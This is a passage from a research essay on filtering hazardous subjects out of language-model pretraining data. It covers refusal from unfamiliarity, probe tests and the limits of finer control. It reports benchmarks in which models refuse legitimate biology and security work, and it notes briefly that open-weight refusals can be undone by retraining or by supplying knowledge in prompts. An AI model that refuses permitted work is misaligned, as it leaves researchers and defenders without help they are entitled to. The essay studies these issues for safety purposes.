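If the explanation is right, refusals are also more likely to fail on questions that use ordinary words, as many health questions do. The model that took a cold for a low temperature had no reason to refuse, because the word had a familiar meaning. Someone who asks about a dangerous subject in plain language might therefore get an answer where a specialist's wording would get a refusal. The answer would probably be useless, but the developer still couldn't count on the model to refuse. Comparing refusal rates for plain and technical questions would be an easy way to test this, but Rathi and Radford did not do so.

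### Harmless subjects that the model barely knows

A model that refuses whatever is unfamiliar might also refuse harmless questions on rare subjects. For example, it could refuse to explain how to tune an Estonian zither, just as it would refuse a question about a disease. The tests on Alpaca don't rule this out, because they mostly cover everyday requests.

The most relevant experiment is on an ordinary, unfiltered model. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, started with Meta's Llama 2 7B and a large set of trivia questions. They put each question to the model 12 times before fine-tuning and counted the wrong answers, which told them how unfamiliar it was. They then fine-tuned three copies:

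- The first copy learned the correct answer to every question.
- The second learned the correct answers to familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones.
- The third saw "I don't know" just as often as the second, but attached to questions chosen at random.

As new questions became less familiar, the first copy gave more wrong answers, while the second answered "I don't know" more often. The third answered "I don't know" at about the same rate regardless of familiarity. So the number of refusals in the training data mattered less than which questions they were paired with.

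Kang and colleagues explain this by what the model can achieve in fine-tuning. It can't easily learn the right answer to a question that is far from anything it knows. It can still lower its loss by learning whichever response does best across all such questions:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in U} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

$U$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the response the developer wants to the $i$-th example, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. $P$ is a single distribution over responses that does not depend on the question. The model then falls back on $P$ whenever a new question is unfamiliar. In a multiple-choice version, half of the unfamiliar training questions had the answer B and the other half had C, and the model drifted towards B and C on other unfamiliar questions.

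In the refusal training that Rathi and Radford gave their filtered models, every medical question is unfamiliar and paired with a refusal, while most general requests are familiar and paired with an answer. A model could fit these examples by learning to refuse anything unfamiliar.

Refusal might not generalise so crudely. Kang and colleagues drew their test questions from the same pool as their training questions, so they didn't show that a refusal learned on one subject spreads to a different one. A model is also more familiar with rare subjects than with removed ones, since it was trained on at least a few pages about them. The probe results suggest that a filtered model's activations separate medicine from other technical subjects, although refusal training may not make use of that.

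The natural fix is to add correctly answered questions on rare, harmless subjects to the refusal training, but by the same mechanism, this would teach the model to answer unfamiliar questions confidently, possibly including some on the removed subject. The developer could instead train the model to say "I don't know" to questions on the rare subjects and to refuse more firmly on the removed one. The model would then have to tell two kinds of unfamiliar question apart, which it couldn't do by familiarity alone.

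A developer might reasonably accept the same refusal for hazardous subjects that were filtered out and harmless ones the model barely knows. A model that knows almost nothing about Estonian zithers shouldn't give advice on them anyway. The refusal should be worded so that it is true in both cases. For example, the model could say that it can't answer reliably, but not that the question is too dangerous, because that would be false for a question about zithers.

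### "I don't know" and "I won't say"

If a filtered model refuses a question because it is unfamiliar, the refusal amounts to "I don't know", even if the developer has worded it as policy. Whether this matters in practice depends partly on how separate refusals based on unfamiliarity and refusals based on policy are inside a model.

Son and colleagues, who found the partly shared direction described earlier, also looked at where in the network the two kinds of refusal diverge. They used 213 sets of four closely matched questions. A set might include a request for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, which the model can't answer, and one for the number of a real private individual, which it shouldn't. The other two questions are harmless versions that it can answer. The activation shifts for the two kinds of refusal were most alike between a quarter and halfway through the network.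 The features specific to refusals from ignorance became prominent only in the last layers.

They also checked which words each direction makes more likely. The shared direction made words like "sorry" and "regret" more likely relative to "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated "presently" and "based", which were associated with ignorance, from "illegal" and "privacy", which were associated with safety. They conclude from this that a model first selects refusal and then selects the reason for it.

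This account is slightly too simple. Even in the early layers, probes trained on refusals from ignorance were poor at identifying safety refusals, so the two kinds must differ somewhat from the start. Son and colleagues also kept only the question sets on which all six of their models behaved as intended, which excludes the cases where the grounds for refusing are least clear.

There is some evidence that the shared direction affects behaviour. Adding either refusal direction to a model's activations generally made the model refuse more of the harmless questions. The effect was large in a Llama model, moderate in a Qwen model and small in a Gemma model, so the strength of the shared mechanism may vary a lot between models.

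The overlap is mostly good news for a developer of a filtered model, because refusing from ignorance probably doesn't need a separate mechanism. The grounds for a refusal also appear late, which suggests that its wording may be fairly easy to change. Son and colleagues found that adding the component specific to safety refusals could make a model's explanation sound more like a safety policy, and adding the one specific to ignorance could make it sound more uncertain.

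However, the overlap is weaker in the direction that matters most for safety. Signals from ignorance are a poor guide to safety refusals, so a model that has learned to refuse medical questions because it doesn't know medicine may still help with a harmful request on a subject it knows well, such as writing a threatening letter. A developer would need to train safety refusals separately, and the order might matter. When Son and colleagues taught their unfiltered models to refuse on safety grounds first and from ignorance second, the models lost general ability and gave fewer correct answers. Reversing the order largely avoided these losses.

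## Why can a filtered model not treat two removed subjects differently?

A filtered model can learn to refuse, but Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering rules out finer control. They base this on a single test, in which they used linear probes to check whether their models could tell two branches of medicine apart, and the token-filtered models did badly.

The result is a good reason to doubt that a developer could get finer control from a token-filtered model. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that document filtering, which O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. used, could allow finer control.

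### The neurology test

Medical researchers post papers on the website medRxiv before peer review, and the site sorts them by field. Rathi and Radford took text from its neurology and infectious-disease sections, both of which fall within the medicine they had filtered out. They tried probes at each layer of their 61-million-parameter models, the smallest in their main series. They used some probes to distinguish text in these fields from non-medical text, and others to distinguish the two fields from each other.

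All the models did about equally well at telling either field from non-medical text. The token-filtered models were "substantially worse" than the unfiltered model at telling the two fields apart, and also worse than the document-filtered one. In the text, Rathi and Radford give no percentages for this gap.

The token-filtered models passed the easier test, so their activations were not poor in general. The unfiltered model of the same size did better on the harder test, so a linear probe can find the distinction in a model this small when the model has learned it.

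The conclusion in the main text is broader than the result in the appendix. In the main text, Rathi and Radford write that filtering struggles to separate the two fields and conclude that it "does not allow for fine-grained control on multiple forget domains". But in the chart's caption, they attribute the problem only to token filtering.

The caption also differs from the main text in describing the probes as classifying documents rather than tokens. If they classified tokens, each token took its label from the paper it came from. The word "patients" would count as neurology in one paper and as infectious disease in another, and near the start of a paper the model has little context for telling which. A low score on single tokens would therefore understate how well the model could identify the subject of a whole question.

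If each word in a question independently indicated the right subject 65% of the time, a majority vote over 15 words would be right 89% of the time. In real questions, though, most words carry no information about the subject, and the few that do are often words the model never learned. "Can lung cancer be cured?", one of the health questions Rathi and Radford used, has only two words that would help identify the subject.

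Rathi and Radford left epidemiology and public health in the training data. This gave the filtered models some help with papers on infectious disease, which often discuss outbreaks, travel and vaccine supply. A token-filtered model should have seen some of this vocabulary in training, but it still did substantially worse than the unfiltered one.

### How the distinction goes missing

An unfiltered model learns to distinguish neurology from infectious disease because this helps it predict text. "Epilepsy" is more likely than "malaria" after a sentence about seizures, and less likely after one about mosquitoes. The model can predict both correctly only if its activations differ between the two cases.

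Token filtering takes these predictions out of the loss. Rathi and Radford don't work through what follows, but the formula for the masked loss shows it fairly directly. At each position $t$, the model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $z_{t,v}$, then turns the scores into probabilities. The loss depends on each score like this:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{t,v}} = m_t \left( p_t(v) - \mathbf{1}[x_t = v] \right)$$

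Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability the model gives $v$. The last term is 1 if $v$ is the next token and 0 otherwise. As before, $m_t$ is 0 for flagged tokens and 1 for the rest. Training moves the score in the opposite direction to the whole expression.

For an ordinary word, the quantity is negative wherever the word comes next, so training raises the word's score in the contexts where it belongs. If the classifier flags a word every time it appears, $m_t$ is 0 at exactly those positions, so they don't raise its score. Everywhere else the quantity is positive, so training only pushes the score down. The model therefore learns the same thing about "epilepsy" and "malaria", that neither ever comes next, and doesn't learn where each would have fitted.

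That explains the words a model writes, but to sort a question it also has to read them. With removal, the model almost never reads either word in training, so training does not push it to represent them differently. With loss masking, the words stay in the input and can help the model predict the unflagged words that follow. For example, the name of a tropical disease might come before "travel", and the name of a brain disorder before "driving". Training can therefore push a loss-masked model somewhat towards representing the two fields differently.

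Masking leaves every filtered word visible to the model, which is an obvious objection to a general claim about filtering. But Rathi and Radford's description of the result covers both kinds of token filtering, so seeing the words was evidently not enough to close the gap in models of this size. The indirect training signal from the surrounding text may be too weak for a small model to pick up, and a larger one might do better.

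Document filtering leaves more medical text to learn from. According to Rathi and Radford's classifier, 37% of the pages in their corpus were more than a tenth medical, but the document filter flagged only 18% of all pages. At least 19% of all pages were therefore more than a tenth medical and stayed in. A document-filtered model is trained to predict the medical words on those pages in their usual context, which is probably why it did better at telling the two fields apart.

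Unfortunately, the same pages also teach medicine, which helps to explain why document filtering slowed medical learning so much less than token removal did. A developer may face a trade-off, since a filter thorough enough to remove a subject may also remove what the model needs to recognise it. Only two kinds of filter have been tested, on one pair of fields, so it isn't known how steep the trade-off is. A model might still learn roughly which words belong together while learning almost nothing useful about them.

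### What a weak signal does to behaviour

Rathi and Radford argue that nothing in training led the model to distinguish the removed subjects, so it responds to both mainly as unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity is enough for the model to refuse both, but responding differently to each would require some other signal that separates them, and the probes found little such signal.

In a hypothetical example, a developer removes two subjects from a model's training data, and the model then receives 1,000 questions, half on each subject. It correctly classifies 95% of them as being on a removed subject, and assigns 65% of those to the right one.

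| How the model responds | Right responses out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One shared refusal | 950 |
| Two responses, always choosing the likelier subject | 618 |
| Two responses, chosen in proportion to the model's confidence | 518 |
| Two responses, chosen by coin toss | 475 |

The third row is there because chat models usually pick their words partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities they compute. If a model assigns a 65% probability to one subject, and that probability is accurate, it would give the matching response 65% of the time and be right with probability $0.65^2 + 0.35^2 = 0.545$, not much better than a coin toss.

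The model would have to assign about 95% of the recognised questions to the correct subject for two separate responses to be right 900 times. The developer might accept a lower rate if separate responses were valuable enough. If a response meant for the other subject is worth nothing, a correct one has to be worth at least 1/0.65, or about 1.5, times as much as the shared refusal. If the wrong response is still half as good as the shared refusal, the figure falls to about 1.3. An error would, for example, refer someone who asks about network intrusion to a biosafety officer, which is fairly harmless because the model has little knowledge of either subject to reveal.

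A weak signal is also hard to train on. Suppose that the developer fine-tunes the model on equal numbers of questions from the two subjects, each with its own response. At the point where the two responses diverge, a model that ignores the subject has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.693. A model that uses a signal with 65% accuracy can get this down to

$$-0.65 \ln 0.65 - 0.35 \ln 0.35 \approx 0.647$$

which saves only 0.046. A signal with 95% accuracy would bring the loss down to 0.199 and save about eleven times as much. With the weaker signal, fine-tuning has very little to gain. The model might just learn to give each response half the time, much as Kang and colleagues' model drifted towards both of the answers that it had seen attached to unfamiliar questions.

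Unequal numbers of questions make this worse. If 900 of the 1,000 questions are about virology and 100 about intrusion, a model that gives every recognised question the virology response is right 855 times, while one that always follows its 65% signal is right 618 times. Even when the signal points to intrusion, virology is nearly five times as likely, so the model is right most often if it never gives the intrusion response. The developer would see high overall accuracy and might not notice that the model never gave the intrusion response. Reporting accuracy separately for each subject would reveal this.

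### Do probe scores predict behaviour?

Fine-tuning can change the model's activations, so the signal may not stay as weak as we assumed in these calculations. Given enough examples, a fine-tuned model should be able to do about as well as a probe does on the original activations, and possibly much better.

Rathi and Radford's other results also suggest caution, because in their experiments probe scores were a poor guide to behaviour. The model trained with removal was the best at refusing medical questions, although probes had recognised medicine slightly less well in token-filtered models than in unfiltered ones. The document-filtered model did worst at that task when it had to refuse in a sentence, although document filtering had come out ahead of token filtering in the neurology test. If probe scores had decided the matter, the order would have been different. (The comparison is loose,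 since the neurology test used models of 61 million parameters and the refusal test used models of 1.8 billion.)

The mismatch doesn't show that finer control would work. The token-filtered model may have relied on unfamiliarity alone to decide when to refuse, but unfamiliarity can't help it choose between two unfamiliar subjects. The probe result is therefore probably a better guide to whether a model can learn separate responses than it was to whether it could learn to refuse, but nobody has checked. As of early October 2026, there seems to be no published replication of the neurology test or experiment that trains a filtered model to give two removed subjects different responses.

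Rathi and Radford came close to testing directly whether a filtered model can respond differently to two removed subjects. They trained models to refuse with a single token. Using two tokens, one for neurology and one for infectious disease, would have provided that test, on models thirty times the size of those they probed.

A few answers to health questions from the study's largest chat models suggest a possible reason. The loss-masked model described an arterial thrombus, a blood clot, as a type of infection. One of the filtered models called bone cysts a type of bacteria. Both answers put a condition in the wrong branch of medicine, as one would expect from a model that has learned little more about a word than that it is medical.

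The loss-masked model did better on some other questions. It connected lung cancer with smoking, and when asked whether diabetic retinopathy (eye damage caused by diabetes) can be corrected, it gave advice on diet and exercise for diabetes. The model trained with removal answered the same question with remarks about therapy and empathy. Rathi and Radford had kept psychology in the training data, so this model may have matched the question to the nearest subject in its training data. These few answers can't establish how often this happens, but they fit the idea that masking preserves more of the distinction than removal does.

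### Larger models

The neurology test used only small models. As token-filtered models got larger, they caught up with unfiltered ones at recognising medicine, and they could also catch up at telling neurology from infectious disease.

Larger filtered models get better at predicting medical text, so they presumably learn more about both fields from whatever the filter missed. This could close the gap between them and unfiltered models, but unfiltered models improve faster, so the gap could also widen. A developer would care more about the filtered model's own accuracy than about the gap. That accuracy seems likely to rise with size, though nobody has measured by how much.

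Even a better probe score in a larger model might not mean that the model separates the fields better. As a rule of thumb, a linear classifier with $d$ inputs can fit almost any labelling of up to about $2d$ points. That is roughly 900 points for the models in the neurology test and 4,100 for Rathi and Radford's largest. A probe on the larger model could therefore memorise the field of many more individual words, even if the model did not group them at all.

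Researchers could separate the two explanations by fitting the probe on some medical terms and testing it on others. If the model represents "epilepsy" and "migraine" as similar, a probe fitted only on "epilepsy" should do better than chance on "migraine". If the probe has only memorised words, it should do no better than chance. Fine-tuning would have the same problem with new terms, since a developer can't include every term a user might type.

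### Subjects that are further apart

Neurology and infectious disease were also never separate forget sets, because Rathi and Radford removed both with a single classifier for medicine. A developer who removes virology and network intrusion would probably use two classifiers. Virology is close to cell biology and intrusion to ordinary computing, both of which would stay in the training data. If a filtered model tends to interpret a question in terms of the closest subject it was trained on, as the answer about therapy suggests, it might distinguish questions about virology from questions about intrusion fairly well without having learned either subject.

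Using two classifiers would not help by itself. Masking gives every flagged word a weight of 0, and removal replaces every flagged word with the same placeholder, so the model gets no information about which subject the word belonged to. If a developer used a different placeholder for each subject, the model might learn that one occurs in text about cells and the other in text about servers. But a user's question contains the original words, so something outside the model would have to replace them with placeholders before the model could use what it had learned.

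Words from the kept subjects are a more promising clue to which removed subject a question is about, although some questions have too few of them. If a model can't interpret the removed words, "How does ■ spread between ■?" could be about a virus passing between animals or a malicious program passing between machines. "How does ■ spread between computers on an office network?" is easy to recognize as a question about malicious programs. The two fields also share words such as "virus", "host" and "infection", so a specialist's question may be harder to sort than it first appears.

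Familiar context that helps the model tell which removed subject a question belongs to may also make it harder for the model to recognize that the subject was removed. The familiar words come from subjects the model is supposed to answer questions on. For example, a question about an office network looks like a question about computing, so the model may try to answer it.

Continuing the example, suppose the extra context raises correct assignment from 65% to 90% but lowers recognition from 95% to 80%. Two separate responses would then be right 720 times out of 1,000, up from 618, and a shared refusal would be right 800 times, down from 950. The gap between them would shrink from 332 questions to 80, but partly because the shared refusal got worse.

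The neurology test probably makes finer control look harder than it would be for two distant subjects. It is more relevant to developers who want a model to respond differently to subjects within one field, such as human viruses and crop diseases, or defensive and offensive computer security. Developers are also most likely to want finer control in these cases, because the legitimate and dangerous questions are most similar.

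### Teaching the names without the content

A model could know which subject a word belongs to but almost nothing else about the word. Many people know that "ribosome" is a biology term but can't say what a ribosome does. If the text left after filtering teaches a model this much, a developer could have finer control without restoring much dangerous knowledge.

How much a filtered model can still learn about which terms belong to which field depends on the filter. O'Brien and colleagues drop only documents with at least two listed terms, so a news report that names one pathogen once, in a paragraph about a hospital, stays in the training data, as does a course catalogue that mentions one laboratory technique. Across hundreds of billions of tokens, such mentions could give the model a decent sense of which terms go together. Token filtering is designed to catch these mentions.

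A developer who uses token filtering could teach the model the names afterwards by briefly fine-tuning it on a glossary that pairs each term with its subject but doesn't define it. The developer may already have the terms, because some filters, including O'Brien and colleagues', start from a list of them. Sorting that list by subject would take far less effort than compiling it did.

Generalisation is the weak point when a developer teaches a filtered model which terms belong to which subject. An unfiltered model already represents related words in similar ways, so a few examples teach it a rule that extends to words the examples left out. A filtered model may represent "epilepsy" and "migraine" as no more alike than either is to "malaria", so learning where "epilepsy" belongs would not help it place "migraine". The developer would have to teach the terms more or less one at a time, though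 parts of words would help a little. Tokens are often fragments, so a model that has learned to associate "neuro" with one subject can apply this to terms that aren't in the glossary.

Users also don't always use the terms a glossary would list. Someone can ask about botulism by describing an illness people get from badly canned food. The model would have to recognise the disease from that description, which takes some of the knowledge that the filter removed. So a glossary might work well for technical questions and poorly for those in everyday language, where even a single shared refusal is less reliable.

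It's also unclear how harmless the glossary is. Knowing that forty terms belong to virology doesn't tell anyone how to do anything with a virus. But someone who later tried to restore the subject by fine-tuning might need slightly less data, because the model would already have grouped the relevant words. The effect is probably small compared with the knowledge still missing, though no one seems to have measured it.

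Even if the glossary worked, the developer would have to fine-tune the model again whenever new terms came into use. A program that checks questions against the same list before they reach the model could be updated in minutes.

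## When is one refusal for every removed subject enough?

If refusal is the best response to every question on the removed subjects, the limit on control does not disadvantage the developer. Telling the subjects apart is useful only when the best response depends on the subject or on who is asking.

How much it differs depends on what the model knows:

| Who asks, and about what | Best response from a model that knows the subject | Best response from a filtered model |
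|---|---|---|
| Anyone, about how to make a nerve agent | Decline | Decline |
| A doctor, about treating someone exposed to one | Treatment advice | Decline and suggest a poisons centre |
| A biologist, about handling virus samples | A full answer | Decline and suggest a biosafety officer |
| A security analyst, about how an intruder's program works | An explanation | Decline and suggest an incident-response team |
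| Someone who says they want to hurt people | Decline and offer no alternatives | Decline and offer no alternatives |

A filtered model should decline in every row of this table because it has no good answer to give, and only the referral changes from row to row. Most of the loss in the table comes from filtering itself, and finer control over the filtered model would not restore the missing answers.

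The loss that finer control could recover is easy to write down. Let $p(s)$ be the share of questions that concern removed subject $s$, and $V(r, s)$ the average value of response $r$ to the people who ask about it, minus any harm it does. The gain from telling the subjects apart perfectly is

$$G = \sum_s p(s) \max_r V(r,s) \; - \; \max_r \sum_s p(s) V(r,s)$$

The first term uses the best response for each subject, and the second uses the best single response for all of them. $G$ is never negative, and it is zero exactly when one response is best for every subject.

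Suppose half the questions are about virology and half about network intrusion. A plain refusal is worth 1, a refusal with the right referral 1.4, and one with the wrong referral 0.5. Perfect control would give 1.4. Always giving the same referral would average 0.95, so the plain refusal is the best of these single responses, and $G$ is 1.4 − 1 = 0.4.

A developer can get much of that without finer control by putting both referrals in the same refusal. Users know what they asked about, so they can pick the right one. If the longer message is worth 1.3, $G$ falls to 0.1. This works for a handful of removed subjects, but a list of fifty referrals would be too long for most users to read.

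$V$ is an average over everyone who asks, so $G$ leaves out differences between users. Even a model that could separate virology from intrusion perfectly couldn't tell a virologist from someone who claims to be one. Telling them apart takes information about the user, which access programmes try to supply.

### The case for a uniform refusal

Rathi and Radford call the coarse distinction sufficient because they only want to avoid "completely unpredictable outputs" on a subject the model knows nothing about, and a refusal achieves that.

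Kyle O'Brien, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, has made a stronger argument, speaking for himself. He thinks the answer depends on the threat model (who might misuse the knowledge and how). Advanced knowledge of biological or chemical weapons may benefit a fairly small group of scientists, while the risk of misuse comes from the general public. A developer could then give more than 99% of users a filtered model, which might still be useful up to about the first year of a PhD. The remaining users would register for a second version, trained further on the removed text.

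So O'Brien claims only that a refusal is enough for most people, provided the rest have somewhere else to go. The 99% is also a guess, and it measures the share of users rather than the share of value. Turning away one virologist during an outbreak could do more harm than turning away thousands of people who were merely curious.

The argument for a uniform refusal is much stronger for some subjects than for others. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need to know how to make a nerve agent. But anyone who runs a server may need to know how intruders get in, so a uniform refusal on network intrusion would turn away many people with good reasons to ask.

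### How often models turn away legitimate users

Several measurements from 2026 give some idea of what is lost when a developer makes a refusal cover too much. They cover models with ordinary safeguards, and none isolates the effect of filtering.

The most detailed refusal test on biology is *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), from the company Applied Scientific Intelligence. It has 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions. The benign version concerns a human protein, the borderline version a protein from a high-risk pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. The team put each of the 141 prompts to 19 models five times. The table gives refusal rates for six of the models. Its last column is the dual-use rate minus the benign rate, a measure called Youden's J, which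 is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 0.13 |

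Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign tasks more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use task. Many of these refusals may come from a filter around the model, since 99.8% of refusals from Anthropic's models had the same stated reason.

Youden's J is a questionable score here because it counts every refusal of a dual-use task as correct. One such task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards a treatment. Weidener and colleagues chose to keep a legitimate research purpose in these prompts and wrote 15 plainly harmful ones separately. Gemini refused 96% of the harmful prompts, and the other five models in the table refused all of them. Calculating the score with the harmful prompts instead of the dual-use ones raises Gemini's from 0.13 to 0.92, close to Grok's 0.97, while Claude Opus 4.7 stays at 0.23. So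 a model can refuse clear requests for harm and still give nearly all the help with research on dangerous organisms that a uniform refusal would withhold.

A filtered model might do better than some of these models on the benign tasks, since it is best at telling kept subjects from removed ones. It would do badly on legitimate dual-use tasks. It would also disrupt an automated research pipeline, where a refusal at one step can stop all the later ones.

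In computer security, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 conversations from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to act on as refusals. The refusal rates were much higher for some of the most important tasks, reaching 43.8% for securing a system against attack and 34.3% for analysing malicious software. The three models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

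The models refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% from students who didn't. When the researchers removed the claim of authorisation from the refused requests and tried them again, the first rate fell to 13.7%. Part of that drop could be chance, since repeating only the refused requests can lower the refusal rate but can't raise it. Still, the models didn't treat the claim as a reason to help. They had no way to check it, and attackers make the same claim.

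A developer can take legitimate users into account without identifying them. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging requests on five properties: how much the response would contribute to an attack, how risky that attack is, how technically complex the request is, how much the response would help defenders, and how often legitimate users are likely to make the request. A filtered model is poorly equipped to apply these criteria within a removed subject, because it would have to tell different kinds of requests apart.

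User reports are weaker evidence, but more recent. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collects complaints about blocked questions on school biology and quotes an Anthropic notice calling the safeguards "intentionally broad right now". Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. It also reports that OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to have models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on them.

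*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes asking several models how a chemical called saponin helps remove human DNA from patient samples so that a laboratory can look for the pathogen's DNA. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. All the other models answered, and the colleague who had written the question scored the best answers, which came from two models with freely downloadable weights, at 85%. This is one question and one judge, but it shows that a refusal may give no protection if the user can get a good answer from another model within minutes.

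### Damage outside the removed subject

A refusal can only help with questions that the model recognises as about a removed subject. If the removal also damages kept subjects, users may get bad answers on those subjects instead of refusals.

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for this kind of damage after unlearning, which removes knowledge from a trained model. Filtering works differently, so their numbers don't apply directly to it. They define a knowledge hole as a valid, harmless question outside the removed material that the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly.

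They used two methods to find questions that the unlearned models answer badly. First, they took keywords from the harmful texts and had a language model write harmless questions around them. For example, a text on mixing chemicals for a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. Second, they used reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. This model got the highest reward, 10, when a valid question produced gibberish. The table gives the share of questions on which each unlearned model's answer scored 1 out of 10, the lowest mark.

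| Unlearning method | Material removed | Questions from keywords | Questions from the trained search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | Drugs, weapons and banned substances | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| GAKL | Drugs, weapons and banned substances | 75.2% | 89.4% |
| NPOGD | Drugs, weapons and banned substances | 31.7% | 82.3% |
| RMU | Hazardous biology | 45.7% | 98.7% |

The 98.7% is 74 out of 75 questions that the search had selected because the model failed them, so it shows that such failures exist but doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter one. The keyword questions are a fairer sample because the researchers wrote them without reference to any particular unlearned model. RMU still failed on nearly half of these, while its score on MMLU, the general exam, fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%. One of the questions it couldn't answer coherently was how virology relates to other sciences.

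Ko and colleagues tried two ways to repair the LLMU model, and neither worked reliably. The first was to fine-tune it on the questions it had failed. One version recovered almost completely on the keyword questions, but 90% of its responses on the removed material became harmful again. Another version kept that figure to 10%, but a new search found other questions on which it failed 65.5% of the time. The second was to add the failed questions to the retain set and unlearn again from the start. Over three rounds, failures on the keyword questions went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%.

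Filtering should do less of this, because it doesn't push a finished model away from anything it has learned. But the small drops on general exams after filtering are no more reassuring than RMU's small drop on MMLU. A developer could run the keyword test on a filtered model and an unfiltered one of the same size, which would take far less computing power than training them. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

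### Partial answers

A developer can have a model give a general answer instead of a full answer or a flat refusal. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person may be planning a party or building a bomb, and a general answer would help with the party without helping much with the bomb.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to handle such questions. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response $i$ by

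$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

where $h_i$ is its helpfulness and $s_i$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. A detailed recipe for a bomb has a safety of 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns little. The model does best by giving as much help as the policy allows, and useful alternatives count as help.

Tests of the method compared two models that were identical except that one was trained with safe completions and the other with ordinary refusals. They also compared GPT-5 with o3, an older model trained on refusals. The tests used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. In the first comparison, safe completions made responses to dual-use prompts safer and slightly more helpful. GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on these prompts, but the two models differ in many other ways.

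On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two models in the controlled pair were equally safe, and the one with safe completions scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Among unsafe responses to these prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers compared the controlled pair on 2,000 prompts and found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the other model more helpful 30% of the time. The rest were ties.

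The helpfulness scale is somewhat biased towards the new method because it gives any flat refusal the lowest score by definition. The new method also does better in the human ratings, which don't have this bias.

A filtered model could use only part of this method. It can answer directly on kept subjects, and it can refuse and offer alternatives if they suit every removed subject. But a safe completion on a removed subject requires an outline of the subject and some idea of which details are dangerous. A model that calls bone cysts a type of bacteria has neither. Training it to give general answers anyway would probably teach it to make them up, by the mechanism Kang and colleagues found for unfamiliar questions.

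Some methods for improving refusals have the same problem. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes an earlier technique, SafeSteer, that shifts a model's activations towards safe content specific to each category of harm. SafeSteer needs a different direction for each category, which a filtered model may not have for its removed subjects. *ALTSTEER*'s own method keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. A general version of that response should suit a filtered model better.

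The developer could also allow partial answers by narrowing the forget set. If the filter removes the details of virology but keeps the outline, the model can answer general questions and refuse detailed ones. To do this, it only has to distinguish kept material from removed material. The drawback, as with any narrow filter, is that a capable model might reconstruct some of the removed details.

### Emergencies and dangerous intentions

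Suppose a farm worker has been splashed with an organophosphate pesticide. These chemicals poison people much as nerve agents do, so a filter for chemical weapons might remove text on the symptoms and treatment. The most urgent advice, to call the emergency services, is the same for almost any poisoning, and a shared refusal can include it. But the user loses advice on what to do until help arrives.

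The worker may not mention organophosphates, and may say only that their eyes are streaming after they sprayed a field. As with other plainly worded questions, the model might then give a useless answer instead of refusing. So a developer who filters out chemical weapons text has a good reason to put first aid in the retain set, even if that leaves in some text about what the chemicals do to the body.

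Dangerous intentions are a different problem because the best response can be to give less help than usual. Under the policy Yuan and colleagues describe, a model should refuse someone who says they want to blow up a building, even if they ask only for general information it would normally give. A filtered model can learn to refuse such requests when the person states the intention in ordinary words.

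A model trained without a subject will do worse at recognizing harmful intent when only an expert would notice it. A question about making a virus spread more easily and one about making a vaccine may look equally unfamiliar to a model that knows no virology, so it refuses both. But a developer may want to review the account of the person who asked about the virus's spread, and the model can't flag that question without flagging the vaccine question too.

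The same person could also ask for help with things the model does know, such as buying laboratory equipment or shipping a package without attracting attention. A filtered model is less likely to work out the purpose behind these requests than a model that understands the removed subject. It may help with each one because none is on a subject it was trained to refuse.

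## Does refusal backed by ignorance hold when someone supplies the missing knowledge?

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can undo its refusal training with little effort. If the model's training data was filtered, they also have to supply the missing knowledge, either by training the model further on the subject or by pasting relevant text into a prompt. Filtering makes the further training harder, though perhaps not hard enough to deter them, and it does very little to stop them from supplying the knowledge in a prompt.

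### Training the knowledge back in

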